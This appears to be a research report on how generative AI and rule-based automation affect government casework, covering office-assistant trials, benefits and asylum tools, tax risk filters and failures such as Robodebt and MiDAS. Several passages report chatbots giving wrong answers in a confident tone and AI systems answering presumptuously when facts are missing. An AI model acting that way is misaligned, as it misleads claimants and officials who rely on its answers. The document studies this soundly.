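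The results by grade do not fit the idea that time savings come mainly from routine work. The government had estimated that routine tasks take 62 per cent of an administrative assistant's time and none of a senior civil servant's. Yet most grades reported similar savings, and the middle and upper-middle grades reported the most, at more than 29 minutes a day. Only 14 administrative assistants answered the survey, so there is almost no evidence about the grade estimated to do the most routine work.

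Over a five-day week, 26 minutes a day comes to 2.2 hours, about a seventh of the 15 hours that the Alan Turing Institute's researchers thought generative AI could support. The Australian Government's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) also draws on staff surveys, so the same doubts about self-reported time apply to it.

### Results by department and by task

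Two UK departments ran evaluations that can be compared with the survey. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 licence holders at the Department for Work and Pensions with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. It estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight common office tasks. The department gave licences only to staff in central offices, not to frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres.

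The 19-minute saving is less comparable with the 26-minute one than it looks, because it seems to describe a typical task and not a whole day. The analysts defined their outcome as an average over the eight tasks, and their separate estimates for those tasks average 19 minutes. Those estimates add up to 155 minutes, or more than two and a half hours a day, but only 30 per cent of users said they saved even one hour, so the estimates for single tasks are probably too high.

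The estimate also depends on whether the analysts adjusted for interest in AI. Managers and colleagues had nominated many of the licence holders, and others had volunteered. When the analysts adjusted for grade, age, type of job and similar traits, the saving was between 10 and 12 minutes. It rose to 19 minutes when they also adjusted for interest in AI, on the reasoning that enthusiasts spend longer on these tasks anyway. But they asked people about their earlier interest only after months of using Copilot, and a good experience may have changed how people remembered it.

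In the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 staff kept diaries of each use, recording how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. Unlike the other studies, the evaluation counted the time as a loss if the user threw the output away or did the task only because Copilot made it possible. This cut the apparent saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

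| Task | Cross-government trial, minutes reported by users | Work and Pensions, minutes a day against non-users | Business and Trade, minutes per use after deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting or editing documents | 24 | 20 | 78 (drafting only) |
| Searching for information | – | 26 | 42 |
| Summarising research | – | 24 | 48 |
| Summarising meetings | – | 9 | 42 |
| Data analysis | – | 15 | 36 |
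| Writing email | – | 25 | 12 |
| Presentations | 19 | – | 0 |
| Scheduling meetings | 9 | 19 | −36 |

The columns use different units, so only the order of tasks within each column means much. Drafting, searching and summarising research rank high in every column where they appear. Scheduling, the most routine task on the list, ranks last in two of the three columns. These results are closer to what exposure scores predict than to what the framework predicts. But the framework can also explain scheduling's low rank, because calendar software had already taken over most of the routine part, leaving little for a new tool to save.

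The Department for Business and Trade also observed six people working with Copilot and five without, and a second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used the tool. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with more than 41 for the other group. Both groups took about seven and a half minutes on email. In Excel, Copilot users were slower and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.7 for the others, although the diaries had shown a time saving on data analysis. Copilot users made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 for accuracy while the others scored 5. With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this. The results are still a reason to be cautious about diaries, since people can believe that a tool saves time on a task it slows down.

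Staff in legal and policy jobs found Copilot less useful than staff in human resources or communications did, because legal and policy work depends on exact wording and context. This is evidence against the prediction, based on exposure scores, for legal analysis, at least for the software of late 2024. The evaluators did not find robust evidence that the time saved had raised the department's productivity, but they had collected little data on the question.

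### Officials who decide claims

Trials of general office assistants are a poor test of administrative decision work, because most of the staff in them did not decide claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) is more relevant. The department tested two tools in 2024. One summarises the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages, and the other finds and summarises official notes on the applicant's country. Neither tool could recommend an outcome.

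Officials with the summaries spent 23 minutes (32 per cent) less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. Officials with the search tool spent 37 minutes less on each case, saving about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Quality reviewers checked a sample of cases and upheld a similar proportion of decisions with and without the tools.

These figures are weaker than they look because officials logged their own times and the summary trial had only 95 comparison cases. Technical specialists also read every summary first and removed the 9 per cent that contained errors or gaps, so officials never saw the worst ones. The 23-minute figure excludes the specialists' time. Without this check, officials would have to read the transcript to find the errors, which is the work the summary was meant to shorten.

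Outsiders cannot easily check further because the Home Office refused a request for more information about how it had evaluated the pilots. The Information Commissioner, who regulates freedom of information, ruled in June 2026 that the department was entitled to refuse (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). By then the search tool was available to every asylum decision-maker, as a minister had told Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2025).

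*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful trial with benefits officials, which found no saving. It studied unemployment claims in Colorado. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator writes questions to one or both of them. The researchers built a tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions. Eight adjudicators worked through a pool of 200 past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others, in random order. Six quality reviewers compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing how each was produced.

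Adjudicators with the tool finished four seconds sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some quick cases took less time, but in complex ones, editing the draft took as much time as the tool saved in writing it. The reviewers showed no clear preference for the assisted questionnaires. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and half believed it saved them time.

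Reviewers preferred the software's unedited drafts to the questionnaires that staff had sent, by 54 per cent to 31, with the rest ties. But they also preferred what the trial's adjudicators wrote without help to the questionnaires staff had sent, by 56 per cent to 26. The adjudicators may have been better than average, or may have taken more care because they were being studied, and they had no backlog. A study that compared AI drafts only with the agency's old files would have reported a success and credited the software with gains that came from something else. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, published by Arnold Ventures, a funder of the project, still refers to a tool that "speeds up unemployment decisions".

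The tool did seem to help two adjudicators, who said that it often suggested topics they would have missed. Their unaided questionnaires had been worse than their colleagues', and the gap closed when they used it. Two people are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that AI may make an office more consistent without making it faster. Because claims data could not leave the state's computers, the researchers adapted a small version of Llama 3, a freely available model from 2024. Repeating the trial with a current model might produce a better result.

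AI assistance has worked better for checking documents. A court can issue a default judgment if the defendant does not respond and the claimant's papers meet a list of legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers judged each requirement with and without an assistant that cited the relevant passages. With the assistant, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement. The results may have been better than in Colorado because a reviewer can quickly check a cited passage, whereas a Colorado adjudicator had to work out whether a drafted question was the right one to ask. The tools and the people also differed, however.

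### When the advice is wrong

An AI assistant's effect on accuracy depends on what people do when it is wrong. For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits in California. The caseworkers help people apply but do not decide claims. The researchers randomly chose 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and set in advance how many suggestions were right.

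| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53 to 73% | 57% |
| 80 to 93% | 73% |
| 96 to 100% | 76% |

Correct suggestions improved accuracy greatly, most of all on hard questions, where it rose from 22 to 68 per cent. Incorrect suggestions did the most harm on questions that caseworkers usually got right alone, cutting their accuracy there by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy. They took about as long with suggestions (37 seconds a question) as without (38 seconds).

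In the two upper bands, the caseworkers would have done better by copying every suggestion. This casts doubt on the common assumption that having a person check the output makes a system safer, but it does not justify removing the person. The real chatbot on which the researchers modelled the experiment answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76 per cent of a sample when it had to reply in its own words, and about one wrong answer in four is too many for people who depend on the money for food.

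Most of these questions have an answer in published rules, so answering them would count as routine under the 2003 framework. Experienced caseworkers still got half of them wrong, because each covers many programmes and cannot remember every rule. Machines can help most with routine tasks that people find this hard.

Nava, the company that built the chatbot, also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in their normal work. The Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports a 40 per cent accuracy gain from the experiment, which is relative to the starting score of 49 and not a rise of 40 points. It also notes that use tended to decline during the pilot.

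### Do people follow algorithms too readily?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice even when it is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment could not detect another kind of automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. This is the more likely danger in a benefits office where software chooses which cases an official sees.

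People do not necessarily trust a machine more than a human adviser. In two experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Regardless of the source, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If officials behave the same way, a person who reviews an algorithm's output will correct it more often for some claimants than for others.

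In decisions with more discretion, there is evidence that overriding an algorithm can make decisions worse or better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* concerns bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. When they did, 90 per cent of judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases to override at random. The other 10 per cent were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

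*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which some child protection workers saw an algorithm's score when deciding which reports to investigate. Showing workers the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 per cent. Workers focused more on children at greater risk without simply following the score, and scrutiny of Black children fell. In simulations, workers using the algorithm outperformed the algorithm alone.

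Choosing which families to investigate is a non-routine judgement with wide discretion, and the machine helped officials without replacing them, as the 2003 framework predicts. This division of labour is not always best, since most judges in the bail study added errors. Neither result establishes whether officials defer more to advice in rule-based decisions than in discretionary ones. An experiment to test this would have to give the same officials both kinds of decision, with advice of the same quality.

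If a caseworker accepts wrong advice about which income counts, a colleague can look up the rule and correct the mistake. But a mistake may never come to light if an official accepts a doubtful opinion about whether a parent is dangerous, because nobody can look up the answer.

### Testing models on benefit rules

Tests of AI systems working without an official show how far a machine could take over rule-bound work. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* describes early experiments in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the official policy documents of seven American states and asked it about food benefits and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that the results were mixed and that ordinary web chatbots often gave wrong answers in a confident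 tone. Models were better at turning policy into program code when the policy was simple and the instructions were detailed.

Unemployment insurance law is a harder test because every state writes its own. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend months compiling the differences, and researchers turned that compilation into a benchmark called LaborBench. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested newer legal research tools on it. They cite an earlier result in which standard tools, which retrieve passages of law and then write an answer, scored only 70 per cent on its yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50 per cent.

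Another difficulty is recognising when a claim cannot yet be decided. In a separate paper on unemployment claims, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) examine "presumptuousness", their term for AI systems' tendency to answer confidently when information is missing. Gathering missing facts is the main bottleneck in these claims, so a system that skipped this step would seem fast but give wrong answers. Judging whether a file contains enough information to apply the eligibility rules is often non-routine, even though the rules themselves may be routine.

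Once someone has stated an eligibility rule, an agency can apply it with an ordinary program instead of a clerk or a language model. The program applies the rule the same way every time, and staff can test it on known cases before anyone relies on it. A language model that answers each question afresh is not guaranteed to be consistent. It may be more useful for drafting the program, because testing can catch its mistakes before they affect anyone's payment.

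### From faster tasks to whole cases

The exposure scores are a better guide than the 2003 framework to which tasks AI speeds up. In the office trials, AI saved the most time on drafting, searching and summarising, which the framework did not expect machines to take over. The scores are a poor guide to how much time AI saves. Their test is whether AI can halve the time a task takes at equal quality, but the savings were 32 per cent on asylum transcripts and a little over 25 per cent on court papers, with no measurable saving in Colorado or on the food-benefit questions. Only summarising reports at the Department for Business and Trade passed the test, in a trial with 11 participants across four tasks.

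Most of this software dates from 2024, and later systems would probably do better on tasks such as spreadsheet analysis. Even with better software, officials will still need time to check the answers they are responsible for, and checking used up the savings in Colorado's harder cases.

The framework's other prediction, that machines replace people in routine tasks, has hardly been tested. Nobody could have observed replacement in the trials with claims officials, because the designers kept a person in charge of every case. One trial that gave software a larger role concerns a non-routine task. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) covers 2,050 refugee cases in Switzerland. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the placement tool randomly assigned half the cases to AI-based matching and half to a control group, and matching improved employment.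 An estimate based on routine shares would have left this task to officials, because nobody can write down a rule for where a particular refugee will find work.

Even a reliable time saving on one task may make little difference to the claimant. In the invented disability claim, weighing the medical evidence takes 90 of the 270 minutes. If a tool cut this by 32 per cent, as it did for asylum transcripts, it would free 29 minutes, about 11 per cent of the working time on the case, and the claimant's wait might not shorten at all. In Colorado, fact-finding can take weeks because the worker and the employer must reply, and better questions would speed it up only if they led to fewer rounds of questions. The trial could not measure this because it used claims that officials had already decided.

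Saving time also reduces a backlog only if staff use that time to decide more cases. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89 per cent of users who saved time spent it on other tasks, which may be valuable but may not include deciding claims. Mistakes take longer to detect than time savings. The asylum pilots ran for two or three months, which was too short for most refused applicants to appeal and for a judge to rule on whether the official had misread the interview.

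A longer trial could assign whole cases at random and follow each one until the appeal deadline had passed. It would record the final outcome for the applicant and the staff time spent at every step, including checking and correcting the software. The Swiss and child protection trials followed people as far as a job or a hospital admission, so governments can run such studies if they are willing to wait for the results.

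## Automated decisions in live use

The trials with claims officials kept a person in charge of every case, but some agencies now let computers issue tax assessments, benefit awards and debt notices that no official has looked at. Most of these decisions would count as routine under the task framework. The agencies' records give some idea of whether the decisions stayed routine once software had to deal with real people's circumstances.

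### Income tax in Germany

German tax offices run income tax returns through a risk filter, a program that looks for signs that the state might lose revenue. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state audit office of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), describes how it works.

1. The taxpayer declares the figures, usually online, and keeps most of the receipts at home in case the office asks for them.
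2. The filter looks for risks, such as a kind of income that the person has not declared before or a figure very different from last year's.
3. If it finds none, the computer can issue the tax notice, and no official learns what the return contained.
4. If it finds a risk, it produces a note about it. An official deals with the notes and, as a rule, with nothing else in the return.
5. The computer also picks returns at random for officials to check in full.

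The federal government gave national figures in a reply to questions from MPs, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025).

| Year | Income tax assessments issued with no official | Income tax returns filed online |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.9% | 76.6% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 78.8% |
| 2024 | 16.7% | 81.1% |

Computers decide about one in six German tax returns on their own, although four in five arrive digitally. In the Netherlands, computers decide about nine in ten. Officials in both countries apply published rates to declared income, so the type of task probably explains little of the gap. The German filter treats a return as routine if it looks like the same person's return from the year before. It therefore treats the return of someone who lets out a flat for the first time as an exception, even though the rules on rental income are written down.

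Baden-Württemberg handled 4.69 million income tax cases in 2024 and automated 15.9 per cent of them, or about 747,000, according to Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). The average time to process a case fell from 63 days to 50 in the same year. Automation can explain little of this drop, because the automated share rose by only three percentage points. Even if each newly automated case had previously taken 63 days and now took none, the average would have fallen by only two days.

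The automated share of tax returns in Baden-Württemberg reached 18 per cent in 2025. Opposition members of the state parliament understood the finance minister to have said that AI processed these returns, and they asked which software was used. Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026) contains his ministry's reply that the filter uses no AI. The tax offices use AI only to look things up and to summarise or translate public information.

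The number of automated notices that are wrong is unknown. German taxpayers lodged 5.9 million objections in 2024 and tax offices changed 2.8 million notices, according to *Fehler in der Steuererklärung gemacht?*, a press release from Lohnsteuerhilfe Bayern, an association that helps employees with their tax. The press release gives a success rate of 68 per cent, but 2.8 million is only 47 per cent of 5.9 million, so the rate cannot be a share of all the objections. The figures also cover notices that officials had checked, not just automated ones.

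The federal finance ministry (BMF) warns in *Statistik über die Einspruchsbearbeitung in den Finanzämtern im Jahr 2021* (2022) that a successful objection does not prove the tax notice was wrong. Some people object only to keep their case open while a test case goes through the courts, and the tax office may settle the objection by marking the notice as provisional. The ministry had no count of all the notices and other formal decisions that tax offices issue in a year, so it could not calculate even an overall objection rate.

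The random checks should be a better test, because officials are supposed to examine those returns completely. Auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate looked at 488 of these returns and found defects in 293, or 60 per cent. The defects included wrong amounts of tax and doubtful claims that nobody had investigated. Officials had made inquiries in only one case in five and had often skipped checks as simple as the distance between a taxpayer's home and workplace. On balance they had set the tax more than €175,000 too low, about €360 per assessment. The state's tax authority replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them to do the checks.

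Officials, not the filter, made these mistakes. But the tax administration relies on the random checks to find what the filter misses, so an official who skims a sampled return also hides any error the filter would have made on it. Bavaria's auditors found similar weaknesses, as well as flaws in the filter itself more than ten years after its introduction. By June 2025 they were largely satisfied with the finance ministry's response, according to Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025). The response was mostly staff training and an approved plan to compare how two of the filter's risk classes work.

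### Social assistance in Trelleborg

In Trelleborg, a municipality in southern Sweden, software decides many applications for social assistance, the last-resort benefit for people who cannot support themselves. The municipality uses robotic process automation, in which a program operates other programs as a clerk would, opening records and copying data from one to another. People meet a caseworker when they first apply and must then reapply every month, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare*. If they reapply online, the software applies rules to approve or reject the application.

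The municipality's presentation in *Work in the future* (Schlyter, 2018) divides the process into gathering information, calculating, deciding and paying, and lists expenses above the standard amount as a separate step. The software gathers information by checking applications against databases such as those of the tax agency and the housing support unit, according to the Eticas Foundation, which studies the social effects of algorithms.

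The monthly renewals are routine largely because a caseworker has already met the person and formed a view of the case. Someone who receives assistance for a year makes one first application and eleven renewals. If all the renewals are online, software decides 92 per cent of that person's applications, but a caseworker has still met everyone who receives assistance. A count of transactions, like the one in the UK study of government services, would not show that the later decisions depend on the first.

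The municipality cut the time to handle an application from ten days to one, according to its entry in the innovation collection of the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. The Eticas Foundation, drawing on AlgorithmWatch, reports that the number of caseworkers fell from 11 to 3 and that far fewer people now receive assistance. It also reports that nobody told applicants about the automation.

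Fewer recipients could mean that more people found work, that the software wrongly refused some, or that monthly online applications put others off. Trelleborg had also changed its policy. Schlyter's presentation contrasts an older approach, built on the right to support, with the municipality's emphasis on self-sufficiency and getting people into a workplace quickly. Nobody can separate the software's effect from the policy's by looking at the totals. Speed and caseload figures also do not show how many decisions were right.

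Ranerup's *Digital Discretion* found that automating social assistance in Sweden had a positive effect on how civil servants use their discretion, mainly on the ethical, democratic and professional values they bring to it. The paper left the long-term effects and the influence on fair and uniform decisions for later research. There was also a dispute over whether Swedish law allowed municipalities, as opposed to state agencies, to automate such decisions.

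Some routine decisions may not be worth making at all. In another Swedish example, older people apply to their local social services for a safety alarm. Mälardalen University's *Are the robots our perfect bureaucrats?* (2020) describes this as a case that should in theory suit a software robot perfectly. Few people ask for an alarm they don't need, and officials reject hardly any applications. But a municipality could then give an alarm to everyone who applies, which would save more work than automating the decision. The best reason to keep an official involved would be that they may notice something outside the task description, such as that the applicant has stopped eating properly.

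### Claims at Services Australia

Services Australia, which pays most of Australia's social security and health benefits, processed 468.5 million claims in the 2023–24 financial year. In October 2024 it had more than 600 automated processes, about 95 per cent of them based on rules, according to its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27*.

- End-to-end automation uses rules to identify claims that are suitable for an automated outcome, and then takes those claims from beginning to end.
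- Partial automation passes specific tasks in a claim to an official, such as an assessment that a person must make. When the official has finished, the claim goes back to the software for an automated outcome.
- Software that logs in to the agency's systems and enters data as a clerk would.

Partial automation applies the idea that a job is a bundle of tasks. The official answers a question from the program and may never see the rest of the claim. German tax officials who deal only with the filter's notes are in a similar position. In both agencies, these cases do not count as fully automated because a person took part, but it is possible that nobody considered the whole case.

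### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Department of Human Services, now called Services Australia, ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019. Robodebt and two other failures involved decisions that had looked routine to the agencies in charge.

| Scheme | What the agency treated as routine | What this displaced | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Dividing annual income into equal fortnights | Finding out what the person earned in each fortnight | Unlawful debts against about 433,000 people |
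| MiDAS, Michigan | Treating a mismatch in records as fraud | Judging whether the person meant to deceive | About 44,000 wrong findings of fraud |
| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | Reclaiming a whole year's benefit for any defect | Judging how serious the defect was and what repayment would do to the family | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims |

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt compared the income people had reported with the annual pay figures their employers had given the tax office. If the two differed, the department asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply or could not supply details, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the result.

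A simplified example shows the error. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job and correctly receives A$500 for each of the other 13 fortnights, a total of A$6,500. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been A$50 a fortnight, or A$650 in all, so the software calculates a debt of A$5,850 even though she owes nothing.

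Every step the software took was routine in the sense of the 2003 framework. It compared two numbers, divided one of them and subtracted. The step that the department left out was slow and expensive but not especially hard, since officials had the power to get payslips from employers. The department replaced it with a formula that is reliable only for people with steady pay, which people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year usually do not have.

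In November 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court test case that it had no proper basis for a debt calculated by averaging. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion and had collected about A$751 million of it from about 381,000 people. In 2023 a Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. The officials who prepared the proposal for ministers left that advice out.

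Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks, which produced the same kind of false mismatch as Robodebt. The system then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using after finding work. If the claimant did not reply within about ten days, the system issued a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

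An overpayment can be calculated, but fraud depends on intention, so an official would have had to ask whether the claimant misunderstood the form, made a mistake or lied. MiDAS treated a failure to reply as fraud. After lawsuits and press reports, the agency reviewed its fraud findings and concluded that 85 per cent of the 40,195 made by the computer alone were wrong. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

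The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had been entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority could reclaim the benefit for the entire year. A parent who had received €10,000 and paid €200 too little of their share could owe the full €10,000. Many families lost their homes or fell deeply into debt.

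For years the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required this. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could reclaim less, although the relevant wording of the law was the same. Anyone classifying the task in 2018 would have grouped it with calculating a child benefit rate, which follows a stated rule and leaves no choice of outcome. A year later they would have grouped it with the late-filing penalty, which an official may reduce. A task can seem to involve no discretion simply because an agency and the courts have read the law strictly.

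Software had a smaller part in this scandal than in the other two. A model trained on past applications helped choose which parents officials would investigate, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. But officials also stopped payments to about 300 families as a group because they used the same childminding agency, a decision that needed no algorithm. The parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

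### Would an official have caught the errors?

Michigan's review also covered 22,589 cases in which an official had taken some part in the finding of fraud, and 44 per cent of those findings were wrong. That was about half the error rate of the fully automated findings, though officials may have received different kinds of case. Even with this amount of human review as a safeguard, an agency would have wrongly accused about 10,000 people.

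Officials can correct a program's decision only if they have information the program lacks and the authority to act on it. Dutch officials who investigated a parent because of a high risk score did not learn why the score was high, and under the strict reading of the law they had to reclaim everything if they found a defect. An official given a Robodebt calculation without payslips could have confirmed only that the division was correct. Payslips would have helped more than a human reviewer, and the same program could have used them to calculate the correct amount.

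Removing the official did matter in another way, because officials hear objections that can reveal errors. When a caseworker makes an unreasonable demand, the claimant objects, and after several such conversations the caseworker may tell a manager that something is wrong. Robodebt and MiDAS sent out demands much faster than complaints could come back. Conversations with claimants are not a sufficient safeguard, since the Royal Commission heard from staff who had raised concerns without result, but a system that issues notices by itself starts without them.

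### Exceptions for staff and paperwork for citizens

Automation leaves officials with the cases that software cannot finish, and those cases take longer than average. In the Netherlands, computers decide 77 per cent of child benefit claims. If an easy claim used to take an official 10 minutes and a hard one an hour, then in every 100 claims the 77 easy ones took 770 minutes and the 23 hard ones took 1,380. Automating the easy claims would therefore remove only 36 per cent of the work. These times are invented, but automation will remove a smaller share of the work than of the cases wherever the easy cases are also the quick ones.

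Exceptions are also harder to staff for. Officials used to learn the rules on simple claims. An agency that has automated those claims must train people on harder cases, such as families with a child born abroad or a parent with three employers. The number of exceptions depends on how cautious the software's designers were. If German tax offices loosened the filter that flags returns for review, officials would see fewer returns, but nobody would know how much tax the state lost unless the random checks improved.

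Automation also moves some work to citizens. Madsen, Lindgren and Melin (2022) call the citizen who uses digital self-service an "accidental caseworker". Officials who filled in forms all day knew what the law meant by "household" or "income", but citizens have to work this out, choose the right form, enter the data and notice mistakes. They may do this perhaps once in a lifetime and at a bad moment, such as after losing a job. People who find this hard ask a relative, a charity or the agency's telephone line, so some of the work returns to the public sector as phone enquiries.

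Estimates of savings seldom count the time applicants spend. If a new online form took each applicant one minute longer than the old procedure, applicants would lose as much time as the UK study of government services assumed officials would save. The government's accounts would still show a gain, because nobody pays applicants for their time.

Before Robodebt, the department had to establish that a person owed money. Under the scheme, people had to fill in forms and, in effect, prove that they did not owe it. Some had to find payslips from several years earlier and from employers that had closed. In Michigan, people had to notice a message in an account they no longer used. These burdens fall most heavily on people who have moved often, changed jobs or been ill, and those people are also more likely to have the irregular records that software flags.

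Automation can reduce work for both taxpayers and the tax office if the state already has the data. In spring 2026, five German states began a pilot in which the tax office prepares the return, and they hope that about a million taxpayers will benefit (Moschinski, 2026, *Ämter übernehmen die Steuererklärung*). About 45,000 people in Schleswig-Holstein have let the office prepare their return. Hesse has sent more than 200,000 proposed assessments to people who have no tax adviser and whose only income is from wages or a pension (ntv, 2026, *Mehr als 200.000 Steuer-Vorschläge an Bürger verschickt*).

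The tax office gets wage and pension figures from employers and pension funds, but it may not know what a nurse spent on a training course. The recipient still has to check whether the proposal leaves out a deduction, and someone who trusts the official letter may pay too much. Checking the proposal is much less work than completing a return, but it is also easy to skip. The risk filter offers little protection against overpayment because it is designed to find returns on which the state might lose money.

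### AI agents in public services

AI agents are programs built on a language model that can carry out tasks for a user as well as answer questions. Governments have begun offering them to the public on a small scale. Ukraine added an agent called Diia.AI to its national services portal in September 2025, starting with income certificates. A person asks for the certificate in ordinary words and receives it without filling in a form.

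Issuing the certificate is routine, since ordinary software can look up a person's income and put it into a template. The new part is understanding the request, which counted as non-routine in 2003. This kind of agent can take back some of the accidental caseworker's job by finding the right service and asking for missing details. If the agent can only choose among fixed services and fill in their fields, its mistakes are limited, because the program behind it still applies the eligibility rules.

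There seems to be no published measurement of how often Diia.AI misunderstands a request or how many people give up and contact an official. Counts of conversations or certificates would not show either. A useful evaluation would follow a sample of requests to the end and record whether each person got the right document and how much time they and any official spent.

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that the UK government had chosen it to build an assistant for the GOV.UK website, beginning with help for people looking for work. Helping someone choose a training course is a riskier task for software than issuing a certificate, because bad advice may not be noticed for months. Nava's food-benefit chatbot made mistakes, but a trained caseworker read its answers. A member of the public who asked the same question directly would have no caseworker to check the answer, although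 newer agents use considerably better models.

Systems that decide large numbers of cases still depend mostly on older technology. Services Australia's strategy classes language models among the "adaptive" automations the agency is still experimenting with, and calls for "off" switches to be built in from the start. An off switch would have been useful in Robodebt, where the government kept raising debts for years after people began complaining about them publicly.

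### Which systems get studied

Scandals and prize-winning projects receive far more attention than ordinary systems, so neither the failures nor Trelleborg shows how often automation goes wrong. Innovation prizes go to agencies that enter for them. Estevez, Janowski and Roseth (2024), in *When Does Automation in Government Thrive or Flounder?*, a book for the Inter-American Development Bank, examine 12 cases and consider risks as well as benefits. They thank government officials, including one from Trelleborg, for sharing their experience. People who run a system know most about it, but they are unlikely to be the first to learn that it has wrongly refused applicants.

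Whether a failure comes to light has little to do with how common it is. Robodebt and MiDAS came to light because they demanded money from people who knew they did not owe it, and enough of those people found lawyers or journalists. Software that wrongly refused a small grant to the same number of people might never cause a scandal, because many of them would assume they did not qualify. People do not complain about errors in their favour. In Rhineland-Palatinate, auditors found more than €184,000 of tax under-assessed and less than €9,000 over-assessed, and almost none of these errors would have led to an objection.

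The solution is to choose systems and decisions for study without knowing how they turned out. An auditor could draw a random sample from the more than 600 automated processes at Services Australia, then a random sample of decisions from each. Experienced officials would decide the cases again from the original evidence, without seeing the first result. The sample should include refusals and abandoned applications. The officials would also need enough time for each file. German tax offices already had a random sample but learned little from it because staff checked it no more thoroughly than their other cases.

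## Legal limits on automated decisions

Rating how routine Robodebt's arithmetic was could not have shown that the scheme had no legal basis. Legislators in several countries now set conditions for fully automated decisions, which an agency issues without any official taking part in the case. These conditions overlap with the routine test, but they apply to a whole decision and its effect on a person, while the task framework classifies individual tasks.

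### Germany: no discretion and no margin of assessment

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act took effect on 1 January 2017. It allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*).

A margin of assessment gives an official leeway in judging whether a legal term fits the facts, a step that comes before any discretion over the outcome. German courts usually review this step in full, but in a few areas, such as exam marking, they accept the official's judgement within limits.

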